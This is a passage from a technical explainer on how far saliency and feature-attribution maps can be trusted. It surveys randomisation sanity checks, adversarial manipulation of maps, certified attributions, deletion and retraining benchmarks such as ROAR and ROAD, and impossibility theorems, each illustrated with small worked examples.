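This is twice the original patch. For the patch (0, 1), the same calculation gives (0, 2). The ordinary gradient also keeps the copies with negative weights. These cancel the others, so the result is (0, 0). In a large random network the cancellation is imperfect, so the gradient looks like noise.

The recovery works because active filters, by definition, point roughly towards the patch, and their other components average out. This takes fewer filters when the filters are small. Nie and colleagues, for example, got a clearer picture from a convolutional network with 64 filters than from a fully connected one with 70,000 hidden units.

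Training changes the map that guided backpropagation produces, but mostly through the lower layers. The first layer of a trained image network typically contains filters that detect edges, and patches without edges do not activate them. Guided backpropagation recovers only the patches that do, so its map resembles the output of an edge detector. When Nie and colleagues used trained weights in the convolutional layers of VGG-16 and random weights in the layers above, the map looked almost the same as for the fully trained network.

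They also found that the guided map barely depends on the class. Across 10,000 ImageNet pictures, changing the class altered the gradient map far more than the guided one. In another test, they made invisible changes to a photograph of a panda so that the network classified it as a "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, while the guided map stayed almost the same.

Edges can appear in plain gradient maps too, as Adebayo and colleagues show with a network that has a single filter. For example, a network might subtract each pixel from its right-hand neighbour, apply a ReLU and add up the results. If a row of six pixels has brightness 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, only the step from the third pixel to the fourth activates a ReLU, so the gradient is −1 at the third pixel, +1 at the fourth and 0 elsewhere. The gradient marks the edge exactly, even though the network is untrained.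 But the gradient depends on the filter, so an outline in a map doesn't prove that the method ignores the weights.

### Why positive-only rules forget the class

In *When Explanations Lie* (2020), Leon Sixt, Maximilian Granz and Tim Landgraf explained why the positive-only rule, used alone, produces nearly the same map for every class. The rule never assigns a negative share, so each layer mixes the relevance further, and the layers below cannot separate it again.

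Suppose each layer has two units. The first passes 70% of its relevance to the first unit below and 30% to the second, while the second passes on 40% and 60%. For class A, all the relevance starts at the first unit, and for class B at the second:

| Layers passed | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.70, 0.30) | (0.40, 0.60) |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) |
| 5 | (0.572, 0.428) | (0.570, 0.430) |

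Every layer multiplies the difference between the classes by 0.3. The product of many matrices with non-negative entries tends towards a matrix of rank one, whose columns are all multiples of one vector. The choice of class can then change the size of the relevance values but not their pattern.

Negative shares can prevent this. If each of two units passes twice its relevance to the unit directly below it and −1 times its relevance to the other, a single layer turns (1, 0) into (2, −1) and (0, 1) into (−1, 2), which triples the difference between them. Convolutional layers mix only nearby units, so if the upper layers keep negative shares, the coarse positions of the resulting relevance can be preserved even when lower layers use a positive-only rule.

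### Can a good method fail?

Suppose a network correctly uses the whole digit to classify a picture from MNIST. The digit is the only object in the picture, so a random network may also respond to it, and a perfect attribution method could highlight it for both networks. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) therefore describes the task as a confounder, because it determines both what the trained network learns and which pictures the test uses.

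They designed tasks in which the correct map should differ from a random network's. In one task, they placed two ImageNet pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and labelled the pair only by the object from a chosen group, here the espresso. A network trained on these pairs reached about 77% accuracy. In their examples, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both pictures for a random one. They got similar results with digits next to rectangles and circles.

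These examples show that guided maps can depend on training. They don't remove the problem Nie and colleagues found, because Yona and Greenfeld compared different networks instead of different classes in one network. A network trained on a task that doesn't require recognising baboons may stop responding to them in its lower layers, where guided backpropagation is sensitive.

Binder and colleagues raise a second objection, that noise improves a method's score. SSIM depends on how two maps vary together within each patch. Two independent patterns of random dots don't vary together, so their expected similarity is close to zero. A program that ignored the network and drew new random dots each time would therefore score better than every real attribution method. Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave much like noise, which gives them an advantage over smoother maps.

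The order of randomisation also matters. If only the upper layers are random, the lower ones still respond to the same parts of the picture. If the lower layers don't respond to a lake or a lawn, the upper layers can't use it, so a faithful map should give it a low score both before and after randomisation.

Strong activations also tend to remain influential. Suppose a unit receives two groups with the same number of activations, those in one group are ten times as large as those in the other, and all of them get random weights with a mean of zero. When the strong group raises the unit's input, the weak group raises it by at least as much only about 3% of the time. Skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged, preserve even more. After Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of a ResNet-34, the network's logits still correlated strongly with the original ones.

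The ranking of methods also reverses when they are tested by blurring the regions they score highest. In this test, Binder and colleagues found that guided backpropagation and several relevance rules identified regions that mattered more to the output than those identified by the gradient or Integrated Gradients. This could be partly because outlines usually surround the main object, which the network often uses. The result is still evidence against treating a low similarity score as a measure of faithfulness. Binder and colleagues accept that randomising the weights should affect a map, but recommend using the randomisation test only to check whether there is any effect.

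### Revised tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to fix the test. They first reversed the order of randomisation, starting with the lowest layers. The maps from all the methods then changed more, including those from guided backpropagation and the positive-only rule, which had seemed almost unaffected before. We would expect this for guided backpropagation from Nie and colleagues' analysis, since its maps depend mainly on the lower layers.

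To reduce the advantage of noisy maps, their Smooth version of the test averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the picture before comparing maps. The gradient and SmoothGrad did worse under this version, while guided backpropagation was barely affected. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. The noise that this averaging removes therefore explains only a small part of the gap.

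Their Efficient version doesn't compare the maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the attributions of each map into 100 bins by value and calculates the entropy:

H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the share of pixels in each bin, so H is low if most attributions have similar values and high if they spread evenly over the bins. The score is the relative increase in entropy after randomising the whole network:

score = (H_random − H_trained) / H_trained

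Hedström and colleagues expect a faithful method to produce more complex maps when the network is random. On their test, guided backpropagation now ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad, but no method was best on every task. In some settings, Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and the epsilon rule scored slightly worse than random attributions.

This score is limited because entropy ignores where the pixels are. Suppose a map of four pixels changes from (1, 1, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 1, 1). Its highlights have moved to the opposite side, but each bin still contains half the pixels, so the score is zero. Hedström and colleagues still found their two versions generally more reliable than the original when they perturbed the inputs and weights, though many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

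### What a pass establishes

The maps from every method that Hedström and colleagues examined changed to some degree, so every method passed a simple yes-or-no test of whether the map depends on the weights. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* calls this dependence a necessary condition that even the most naive method should satisfy.

An attribution map can pass the randomisation test and still be badly wrong. Suppose we multiply every number in a gradient map by −1. The new map changes exactly as much as the old one when we randomise the network, so it does equally well in the test, but it shows every feature as having the opposite effect.

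A method can also pass the sanity checks after a fairly small modification. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) compares the gradients of all the logits to decide which pixels to remove from the map. With this change, both gradient times input and relevance propagation pass. The paper suggests developing less disruptive tests, because randomising a whole layer is a drastic change.

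A failure can still be informative if we know its cause. Guided backpropagation's map barely depends on the upper layers or on which class is being explained, so it is poor evidence about why a network chose one class over another. The same is true of the positive-only rule when it is used throughout a deep network.

### A constant added to the input

We can also check whether a map stays the same when nothing relevant changes. In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* (2017), Pieter-Jan Kindermans and colleagues tested this by adding a constant to every input and adjusting the first layer's biases to cancel it.

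Take f = 3a + b again, with a = 1 and b = 10. A second network receives the same data, except that every value of a is 3 higher. Writing a′ for a + 3, it computes f′ = 3a′ + b − 9. Both networks give 13 here, and they agree on every other example too. Their attributions are:

| Method | Original data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Gradient times input | (3, 10) | (12, 10) |
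| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 0) | (3, 10) | (12, 10) |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline shifted with the data | (3, 10) | (3, 10) |

Gradient times input now ranks *a* first only because we encoded the data differently. Image software often makes this kind of shift by subtracting the average brightness before passing a picture to the network. Integrated Gradients avoids the problem if its baseline represents the same picture in both encodings. Kindermans and colleagues found that a black image met this condition but a list of zeros did not.

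This doesn't violate implementation invariance, because f and f′ are different functions of the numbers they receive. It does show that multiplying by the input makes sense only if zero has a meaning, such as the absence of ink on a page.

### The same function added to every logit

A similar problem affects the output. A classifier normally uses a softmax to turn its logits into probabilities, so adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. This amount can be any function g of the input.

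Suppose c is the brightness of a pixel on a cow and s that of a pixel in the sky. One network has these logits:

cow = 3c, horse = c

A second network adds 50s to both:

cow = 3c + 50s, horse = c + 50s

The two networks assign the same probabilities to every picture, but the gradient of the cow logit with respect to (c, s) is (3, 0) in the first network and (3, 50) in the second. A gradient map of the second network would highlight the sky, which has no effect on its classifications. Suraj Srinivas and François Fleuret used this argument in 2021 to show that logit gradients can be arbitrary without affecting a classifier's behaviour. Integrated Gradients and relevance propagation have the same weakness when applied to a single logit.

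The usual training objective depends only on the probabilities, so it does not directly penalise such a term. We can't tell from this alone whether ordinary training produces large terms of this kind, or how much they distort the maps of real networks.

One response is to attribute the difference between the cow and horse logits, which the shared term cannot affect. This difference is 2c in both networks, and its gradient is (2, 0). The experiments on "Mary" and "John" also used a logit difference, so any term common to both names' logits would have cancelled.

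We can also attribute the probability itself, but it saturates when the network is confident, so its gradient is close to zero. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* reports that gradients of the softmax outputs did not work well in its experiments. Integrated Gradients can handle the saturation by starting from a baseline where the probability is low.

A logit difference avoids this saturation, but we must choose which class to compare against. With 1,000 classes there are 999 possible comparisons, and a pixel that helps the network tell a cow from a horse may not help it tell a cow from a bison.

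## How far can an attribution map change while the prediction stays the same?

Two networks can have very different attribution maps even if they assign the same probabilities to every picture. A single network can also produce very different maps for two pictures that look identical to a person and receive the same label. Researchers have shown both effects by altering networks or pictures.

### Small changes to the picture

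Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for tiny changes to a picture that altered its attribution map as much as possible. No colour value could change by more than a fixed amount, such as 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, and the predicted label had to stay the same. Some searches lowered the scores of the highest-scoring pixels, some moved the map's centre of mass, and others shifted the attributions towards a chosen region. In one example, a photograph of a trailer truck kept its label while the map's focus moved to a cloud above the truck.

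One experiment tested maps from the input gradient, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients on 512 ImageNet pictures, using SqueezeNet, a small image classifier. Even randomly raising or lowering each pixel value by 8 left, on average, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels in the top 1,000. Changes designed to alter the maps had a much larger effect, though Integrated Gradients was the hardest method to manipulate.

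In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) tested six attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation and relevance propagation, on 100 pictures each. For each picture, they looked for a barely visible change that would make its map resemble one chosen in advance, the map of a different picture. A photograph of a dog, for example, received the map of a cat. The labels assigned by the network, VGG-16, never changed, and its outputs typically moved by only about 0.001.

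### Moved pixels and changed maps

The overlap between two sets of top pixels can overstate how much a map has changed. If a map highlights a vertical line one pixel wide, and the line moves one pixel to the right, the overlap falls to zero. In *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* (2024), Kamath, Mittal and colleagues therefore also count a top pixel as preserved if it lies in a small window around one of the other map's top pixels. When they attacked Integrated Gradients maps of handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, the overlap was near 40% by the strict count but above 90% with windows of 3 by 3 pixels.

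However, wide windows also make unrelated maps look similar. On ImageNet, the overlap for Integrated Gradients after random noise rose from 26% to 71% when measured with 7-by-7-pixel windows. If we scatter two unrelated sets of 1,000 pixels over a 224-by-224 picture, only about 2% of the pixels coincide, but about 62% of one set falls inside the windows around the other. Real top pixels cluster, which lowers this figure, but we can't interpret the 71% without knowing the overlap between unrelated maps.

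Kamath and colleagues also showed people the maps of a picture before and after a change. They report that 70% of the answers agreed with the tolerant measure. But they counted an answer as agreement unless the person preferred the original map, even if the person said the two maps looked different but both related to the picture. The survey is therefore weak evidence that people see the maps as alike.

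### Why the gradient can turn while the output stays still

An attribution map can change completely while the output stays the same. For example, a ReLU network can compute max(a, b) as b + ReLU(a − b). At a = 1 and b = 0.99, the output is 1 and the gradient is (1, 0). Swapping the two values changes each input by only 0.01 and leaves the output at 1, but the gradient becomes (0, 1), so all of the attribution moves from a to b.

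The inputs that produce the same output form a contour, like a line of equal height on a hiking map, and the gradient is always perpendicular to it. The contour of max(a, b) consists of two straight lines that meet at a right angle, so the gradient turns by 90 degrees at the corner. Dombrowski and colleagues prove a general limit for smooth networks whose gradient stays away from zero. If h is the gradient scaled to length 1, and p and p₀ are nearby inputs on the same contour, then

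‖h(p) − h(p₀)‖ ≤ λ × d(p, p₀)

Here d is the distance between the inputs along the contour, and λ is the contour's largest curvature in that neighbourhood. A circle's curvature is 1 divided by its radius, so moving 0.01 along a circle of radius 1 turns the gradient by about 0.6 degrees, while the same move along a circle of radius 0.01 turns it by about 57 degrees.

An attacker can change a photograph in many directions without changing the score, because a contour of equal score in a space of D inputs has D − 1 dimensions. Ghorbani and colleagues found that the direction that changes the map fastest can be perpendicular to the one that changes the score fastest. They also found that maps were more fragile for ImageNet photographs than for much smaller pictures, which they had expected because tiny changes to many pixels add up.

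### Smoothing the corners

At a corner, the curvature has no upper limit. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore compute the map from a copy of the network in which the softplus function, (1/β) × log(1 + exp(βz)), replaces each ReLU. Softplus is a smooth curve that approaches the ReLU as β grows. The curvature is then at most β times a constant that depends on the weights, so a smaller β gives a tighter limit. For max(a, b), the gradients before and after the swap are:

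| Activation function | Before, at (1, 0.99) | After, at (0.99, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Softplus, β = 100 | (0.73, 0.27) | (0.27, 0.73) |
| Softplus, β = 1 | (0.5025, 0.4975) | (0.4975, 0.5025) |

Averaging gradients over noisy copies of the input, as SmoothGrad does, has a similar effect. For a network with one layer, Dombrowski and colleagues prove that softplus gives exactly the average gradient under a particular bell-shaped noise distribution. But softplus needs only one forward and one backward pass. Both methods recovered the original maps from manipulated pictures. They also made manipulation substantially harder, though still possible, when the attack targeted the smoothed maps.

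The smoothed copy is a different function from the network that makes the predictions. With β = 1, the copy of max(a, b) outputs about 1.69 at (1, 0.99) instead of 1. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, smoothed a trained ResNet-50 this way. The smoothed network's maps were almost perfectly stable, but its accuracy on a dataset with ten classes was 10%, which is no better than guessing.

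### Changes to the network

*Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (2019) trains the network further, without altering the pictures, so that its maps change while its accuracy holds. In one experiment, the researchers first trained a network to resist adversarial examples and then moved the regions that Grad-CAM highlighted. The network kept its accuracy on both ordinary and attacked pictures during the second stage, so adversarial robustness did not prevent this manipulation.

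*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) explains where the freedom comes from. Real data fill only a small part of the space of possible inputs. Many functions agree on that part and differ elsewhere, and their derivatives in directions perpendicular to the data can take any value. Suppose two features are always equal in the data. Three networks then give the same output for every real example:

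| Network | Gradient |
|---|---|
| x₁ | (1, 0) |
| x₂ | (0, 1) |
| 51x₁ − 50x₂ | (51, −50) |

Accuracy tests on real data cannot distinguish these networks. The owner of an unfair model could use this to make the model look fair, which is what "fairwashing" in the title means. Smoothing would not prevent this, because all three functions are linear and have no curvature to remove. The functions do respond identically along the one direction that occurs in the data, since raising both features together by 1 raises each output by 1.

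### What does an unstable map prove?

Dombrowski and colleagues see a clear problem for a doctor who relies on a map to make a clinical decision. Ghorbani and colleagues share the concern but think the maps differ because the network itself is fragile. They do not conclude that the attribution methods are broken, because the gradient correctly measures the network's sensitivity at one input both before and after the change.

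For max(a, b), a map of sensitivity such as the gradient should change, because the network responds only to a before the swap and only to b after it. It is less clear whether a map of contribution should change. With a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients also assigns the whole output to a before the swap and to b after it, while Shapley values barely move, from about (0.505, 0.495) to (0.495, 0.505). These two reasonable methods disagree about the same network and inputs, so part of the instability comes from the choice of method.

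There is a similar dispute about altered networks, because further training may have changed what the network relies on as well as its map. *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* considers this objection and tests it by removing pixels in order of their attributions. If the original map still identifies the pixels that matter most to the altered network, the new map is probably misleading. But removing pixels also creates inputs unlike the real data. If we set x₁ to zero and leave x₂ at 1, the three networks in the table above output 0, 1 and −50, so they compute different functions even though no real example shows the difference.

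Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, try to separate the weaknesses of the attribution method from those of the network. They argue that inputs that look alike to a person can be very different to the network. In one test, they added random noise of up to 0.05 per value to copies of a picture, and the network mislabelled about half of them. They therefore count two inputs as similar only if the logit of the predicted class is also nearly the same. For each picture, they train a generator to produce such inputs, then measure the average distance between the attribution maps.

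They compared accurate and inaccurate networks on handwritten digits, small colour photographs and chest X-rays. Their measure ranked the attribution methods in the same order for both networks, while an older measure ranked them differently. This suggests that the new measure depends less on how well the network was trained, but a consistent ranking can still be wrong. The measure uses the distance between maps without adjusting for scale, so a method whose attributions are all ten times larger scores ten times worse on any network.

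Two inputs can also have nearly equal logits for different reasons. The function 3a + b equals 13 at both (1, 10) and (4, 1), but its two terms contribute 3 and 10 at the first point and 12 and 1 at the second. A faithful map should change between them. The experiments also allowed logits to differ by up to 5, which is enough to change the odds between two classes by a factor of about 150.

Kiourti and colleagues also found that SmoothGrad was the second most stable method but the least faithful, as judged by the effect of removing features. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input were less stable but more faithful. They ask whether stability and faithfulness conflict in trained networks, but their experiments are not enough to answer this.

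### Certificates for individual pixels

A certificate proves a limit on how much any attack below a given size can change an attribution map, whereas an experiment can show only that a particular attack failed. Earlier certificates limited the overall difference between the maps before and after an attack. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) certify individual pixels in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, using a procedure that works with any attribution method.

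One certification procedure makes 100 copies of a picture, adds different random noise of standard deviation σ to each, and computes an attribution map for every copy. It then sets the top K% of pixels in each map to 1 and the rest to 0. It certifies a pixel as important if its value is 1 in nearly all the maps, and as unimportant if its value is 0 in nearly all of them. It leaves the remaining pixels uncertified.

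This works because a small change to the picture shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so a large majority cannot become a minority. If more than a share τ of all possible noisy copies agree, the verdict holds for every change shorter than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(τ)

Φ⁻¹(τ) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a share τ of a normal distribution lies. With σ = 0.15 and τ = 0.75, R is 0.15 × 0.674, or about 0.10. Because 100 copies give only an estimate of the true share, the guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence.

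The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. If colour values run from 0 to 1, an attacker limited to a length of 0.10 can change one value by about 25 of the 255 brightness steps, or all 150,528 values by less than a tenth of a step each. Changing every value by 8 steps, as Ghorbani and colleagues did, gives a length of about 12. The certificates therefore cover far smaller changes than the early attacks used.

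Anani and colleagues tested 12 attribution methods on five ImageNet classifiers, using 100 pictures. At the input-pixel level, they could certify almost nothing for Integrated Gradients or gradient times input. Relevance propagation did much better, and RISE did best. RISE covers random parts of the picture with masks, then averages the masks, weighting each by the network's score for the masked picture. But it used 6,000 masks per map, so computing maps for 100 noisy copies of a picture requires about 600,000 runs of the network.

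Anani and colleagues could certify more pixels for most methods when they computed the maps at the network's last spatial layer. That layer has a coarse grid, 14 by 14 cells in their vision transformer, so the maps lose fine detail, as Grad-CAM maps do. The certificate also doesn't cover the sizes of the attributions or their order within each group, and it applies to the majority result over noisy copies of the input, not to the original map.

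A map can have a high share of certified pixels and still be uninformative. In the convolutional networks, the gradient and guided backpropagation had very high shares at the last layer because their maps there were almost constant grid patterns. These maps located objects no better than chance.

All these certificates concern an attacker who wants to change the map. In *EnsembleSHAP*, Wang and Jia (2026) consider an attacker who changes the prediction and tries to keep the altered features out of the explanation. They provide a guarantee against this for classifiers that vote over random subsets of the features.

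### Stability from ordinary training

Training can also reduce the curvature of the network itself. Some researchers add a penalty for unstable maps to the training objective, but Mehrpanah and colleagues got a similar benefit by raising the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights.

Near a minimum, the training loss for a single weight θ is approximately ½cθ², where c is the curvature. One step with learning rate η changes θ to (1 − ηc)θ. If ηc is greater than 2, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last, so training can settle only where the curvature is below 2/η. This limit is 20 for a learning rate of 0.1 and 4 for a rate of 0.5.

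This limits curvature with respect to the weights, but the stability of a map depends on curvature with respect to the input. The two are related. For a unit that computes s(wx), the curvature is x²s″ with respect to the weight and w²s″ with respect to the input, so a smaller s″ reduces both. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove a version of this link for whole networks, assuming that training has nearly converged and that a ratio corresponding to x²/w² does not fall as the learning rate rises.

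They tested the idea on Imagenette, a ten-class dataset, by searching for the small change to each picture that turned its gradient map the furthest. Their score is 0 if the map keeps its direction and about 2 if it reverses. For a ResNet-50, a larger learning rate lowered the average score from 0.61 to 0.10, which reduces the turn from about 36 degrees to about 6. Scores varied widely around these averages. Accuracy rose from 77% to 83%. An explicit penalty on the input gradient achieved almost the same stability and slightly higher accuracy, but training took about four times as long.

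The benefit often disappears for maps that use a transformer's attention weights as attributions. Larger learning rates tend to produce larger attention scores, which concentrate the weights on fewer tokens. With two tokens, scores of 1 and 0 give weights of about 0.73 and 0.27, and an attacker who swaps the scores moves the map by a distance of 0.65. Scores of 5 and 0 give weights of about 0.993 and 0.007, and the same swap moves the map by 1.40. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove more generally that the more concentrated the attention can become, the further an attacker can move it.

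Larger learning rates did stabilise the attention maps when the softmax was replaced with a form of attention whose weights need not add up to 1. The result depended heavily on the choice of activation function, and the weights of existing pretrained models cannot be reused after this change. All the networks were trained from scratch on small datasets, so it is still unclear whether the learning rate has the same effect in large pretrained transformers.

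## How can an attribution be tested, and what can no method show?

Randomisation tests show whether an attribution map depends on what the network has learned, but not whether it ranks the right features first. Researchers usually check the ranking by removing the highest-scoring features and measuring how the network's output changes.

### Deleting features in order of importance

A deletion test removes the pixels with the highest attributions first, for example by painting them grey, and records the class score as more pixels disappear. If the ranking is faithful, the score should fall quickly. The reverse test removes the lowest-ranked pixels first, and the score should stay high for as long as possible.

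These tests need no human annotations, but the altered pictures are unlike anything in the training data, so the score can fall even if the deleted pixels were unimportant. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect with a ResNet-50 that classified 76.68% of ImageNet pictures correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but new networks trained on pictures altered in the same way reached 63.53%. So most of the useful information was still there, and the original network failed mainly because it had never seen such pictures.

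### Retraining after each deletion

Hooker and colleagues therefore proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain"). For each attribution method, they computed maps for all the training and test pictures and replaced the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour. They then trained five networks from scratch on each altered dataset. The better the ranking, the further accuracy should fall. As controls, they ranked the pixels at random and with a simple edge filter, neither of which uses the network.

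On three large image datasets, the input gradient, guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients did no better than the random ranking. SmoothGrad, which here averaged the maps from 15 noisy copies of the image, did worse than a single map. Two variants did far better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the attributions before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance. If a pixel has gradients of 3 and −3 in two noisy copies, SmoothGrad gives it 0, while both variants give it 9.

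Because it retrains, ROAR has the weakness of testing different networks from the one that produced the maps. Hooker and colleagues illustrate the benefit of retraining with a linear model of 16 features, four of which carry information about the label. They used the worst possible ranking, with the 12 uninformative features first. Deleting those features without retraining quickly reduced accuracy, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining, accuracy held until the deletions reached the informative features.

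But the original model may have used the uninformative features. Suppose x₁ is a signal plus some noise and x₂ is the same noise alone. The best model is x₁ − x₂, which recovers the signal exactly, so it depends on x₂ even though x₂ alone has no connection with the label. The 16 features also share a source of noise. The original model can use the 12 uninformative ones to cancel it, while a retrained model can cancel it by combining the remaining four. ROAR therefore measures how much the deleted features matter to a network retrained without them, which may differ from how much the original network used them.

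ROAR also favours blurry maps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran the test on small colour photographs. With Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation, 70% of the pixels could be removed before accuracy dropped, while Grad-CAM did much better.

 The paper's own method caught up with Grad-CAM once the researchers smoothed its maps.

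Song, Cha and Seo (2023) found in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* that smoothing a finished map often improves its ROAR score, even though smoothing uses neither the network nor the data and so cannot add information about the network. They also found that blurriness was consistently associated with good scores on three image datasets. This is probably because neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so a network can infer a single missing pixel from the pixels around it, but not one in the middle of a large hole. Grad-CAM's coarse grid may therefore account for part of its advantage.

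### Information in the shape of the mask

Deleting pixels can also add information. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical task in which the label is the side of the picture, left or right, where an object appears. A good attribution map highlights the object, so the test deletes the object and leaves a hole in its place. A network retrained on the altered pictures can infer the label from the position of the hole. Its accuracy doesn't drop, so the test wrongly rates the map as poor.

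Rong and colleagues describe the leak with mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. If C is the class, M the mask of deleted pixels and x′ the altered picture, then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side of the equation limits the accuracy that a retrained network can reach. On the right side, the first term is the information in the remaining pixels, which the test is meant to measure. The second is the information in the mask, and the third is what the mask would add once the altered picture is known. Suppose the two classes, left and right, are equally likely and the background is blank. The remaining pixels reveal nothing, and the mask reveals the class, which is 1 bit. The third term is zero because the hole is visible in the altered picture. The total is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit, which is enough for perfect accuracy.

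Their alternative, ROAD ("remove and debias"), fills each gap with values estimated from the surrounding pixels, plus a little noise. This makes the mask hard to detect, so the third term nearly cancels the second. Rong and colleagues found that retraining then made little difference to the results, and skipping it saved up to 99% of the computation. Attribution methods had often ranked differently depending on whether the most or the least important pixels were deleted first, and ROAD made the two rankings much more consistent. But Song and colleagues found that ROAD is also biased toward blurry maps.

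*Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) removes the leak by choosing masks independently of the picture, its label and the attribution method, so the mask contains no information about the class. The training pictures also have the same kind of gaps as the test pictures, so the results apply to networks trained on such pictures.

### Tasks with known answers

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by inventing a task whose relevant features they know. In *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) trained small convolutional networks and transformers on 21 datasets built from the logical functions AND, OR and XOR (true when exactly one input is true). Most of the datasets also contained inputs that never affected the label. Any input needed to determine the label should score higher than these irrelevant ones.

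None of the 14 attribution methods achieved this consistently, even on networks with 100% accuracy. Integrated Gradients did best, but it ranked at least one needed input below an irrelevant one in 26% of cases, averaged over the two classes. DeepLIFT did so in 32% of cases, an approximation of SHAP in 45% and Grad-CAM in 46%. XOR was generally the hardest function.

A simple calculation shows why one number per feature can be ambiguous. These are the Shapley values for two inputs that are both 1, with a baseline of (0, 0):

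| Function | Output | Attributions | Output after setting one input to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | (½, ½) | 0 |
| OR | 1 | (½, ½) | 1 |
| XOR | 0 | (0, 0) | 1 |

AND and OR get identical attributions, although AND needs both inputs to be true and OR needs only one. For XOR, both attributions are zero even though changing either input changes the output. Schwenke and Atzmueller recommend methods that also score pairs of inputs.

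We cannot fully tell what a network does from known labels. A network can classify every example correctly even if an irrelevant input slightly shifts its logits, in which case a nonzero attribution for that input is faithful. Schwenke and Atzmueller acknowledge this problem, and Sarpong and Commey describe a protocol for text that reduces it. Researchers plant a shortcut word in the training data and verify that the trained model relies on it before checking whether an attribution method ranks the word near the top.

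### When methods disagree

Users often face several maps of the same prediction and don't know which to trust. Krishna and colleagues called this the disagreement problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Of the data scientists they interviewed, 84% said they encountered it in their daily work. According to Sarpong and Commey, the study compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5.

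The tests don't settle such disputes, because their results also conflict. Sarpong and Commey cite earlier work in which the method that ranked highest on one faithfulness measure often ranked lowest on another.

Some disagreement between attribution methods is harmless because the methods measure different things, as a gradient and a Shapley value do. Sarpong and Commey suggest first checking that both methods explain the same output and use the same features, then comparing their baselines and how they remove features, and then measuring each method's approximation error. Only disagreement that remains after these checks is a real conflict between the methods.

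*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains models so that different attribution methods agree more. This may reduce confusion, but agreement is not evidence of faithfulness, since two methods can make the same error.

Papers often omit the details needed for such comparisons. In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed a checklist of ten items that every attribution study should report:

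- *The question:* the model and the output being explained, what counts as a feature and how the map is displayed, and the baseline.
- *The method:* how it removes or perturbs features, its path or sampling scheme, which axioms it satisfies, and its approximation error and random seeds.
- *The evidence:* the results of a randomisation test, at least one measure each of faithfulness and stability, and the known failures that could apply.

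The checklist would make studies easier to reproduce and compare. It cannot supply information that the attributions themselves lack.

### The impossibility theorem

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that, for complete and linear methods such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP, one cannot safely infer from a positive attribution that raising the feature would raise the output, or from a zero attribution that the feature has no effect. People often make both inferences.

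One feature is enough to see the problem. Take a baseline of 0, an input of 1 and two functions:

f(t) = t

g(t) = 2t up to t = 0.75, and 3 − 2t after that

| | f | g |
|---|---|---|
| Output at the baseline, t = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output at the input, t = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Attribution | 1 | 1 |
| Slope at the input | 1 | −2 |
| Output at t = 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

Completeness requires the only feature to receive the whole change in output. Integrated Gradients, for example, adds up g's slopes along the path and gets 2 × 0.75 − 2 × 0.25 = 1. Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove that the same holds for a function of many features that depends on only one of them, provided the method gives zero to features that never affect the output.

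Both attributions are correct as contributions, since moving t from 0 to 1 raises each output by 1. But someone who wants to raise the output further would need to increase t for f and decrease it for g, and they cannot tell from the attribution which function they have. If g turned downwards at t = 0.5 instead, its attribution would be 0 even though its slope at the input would still be −2.

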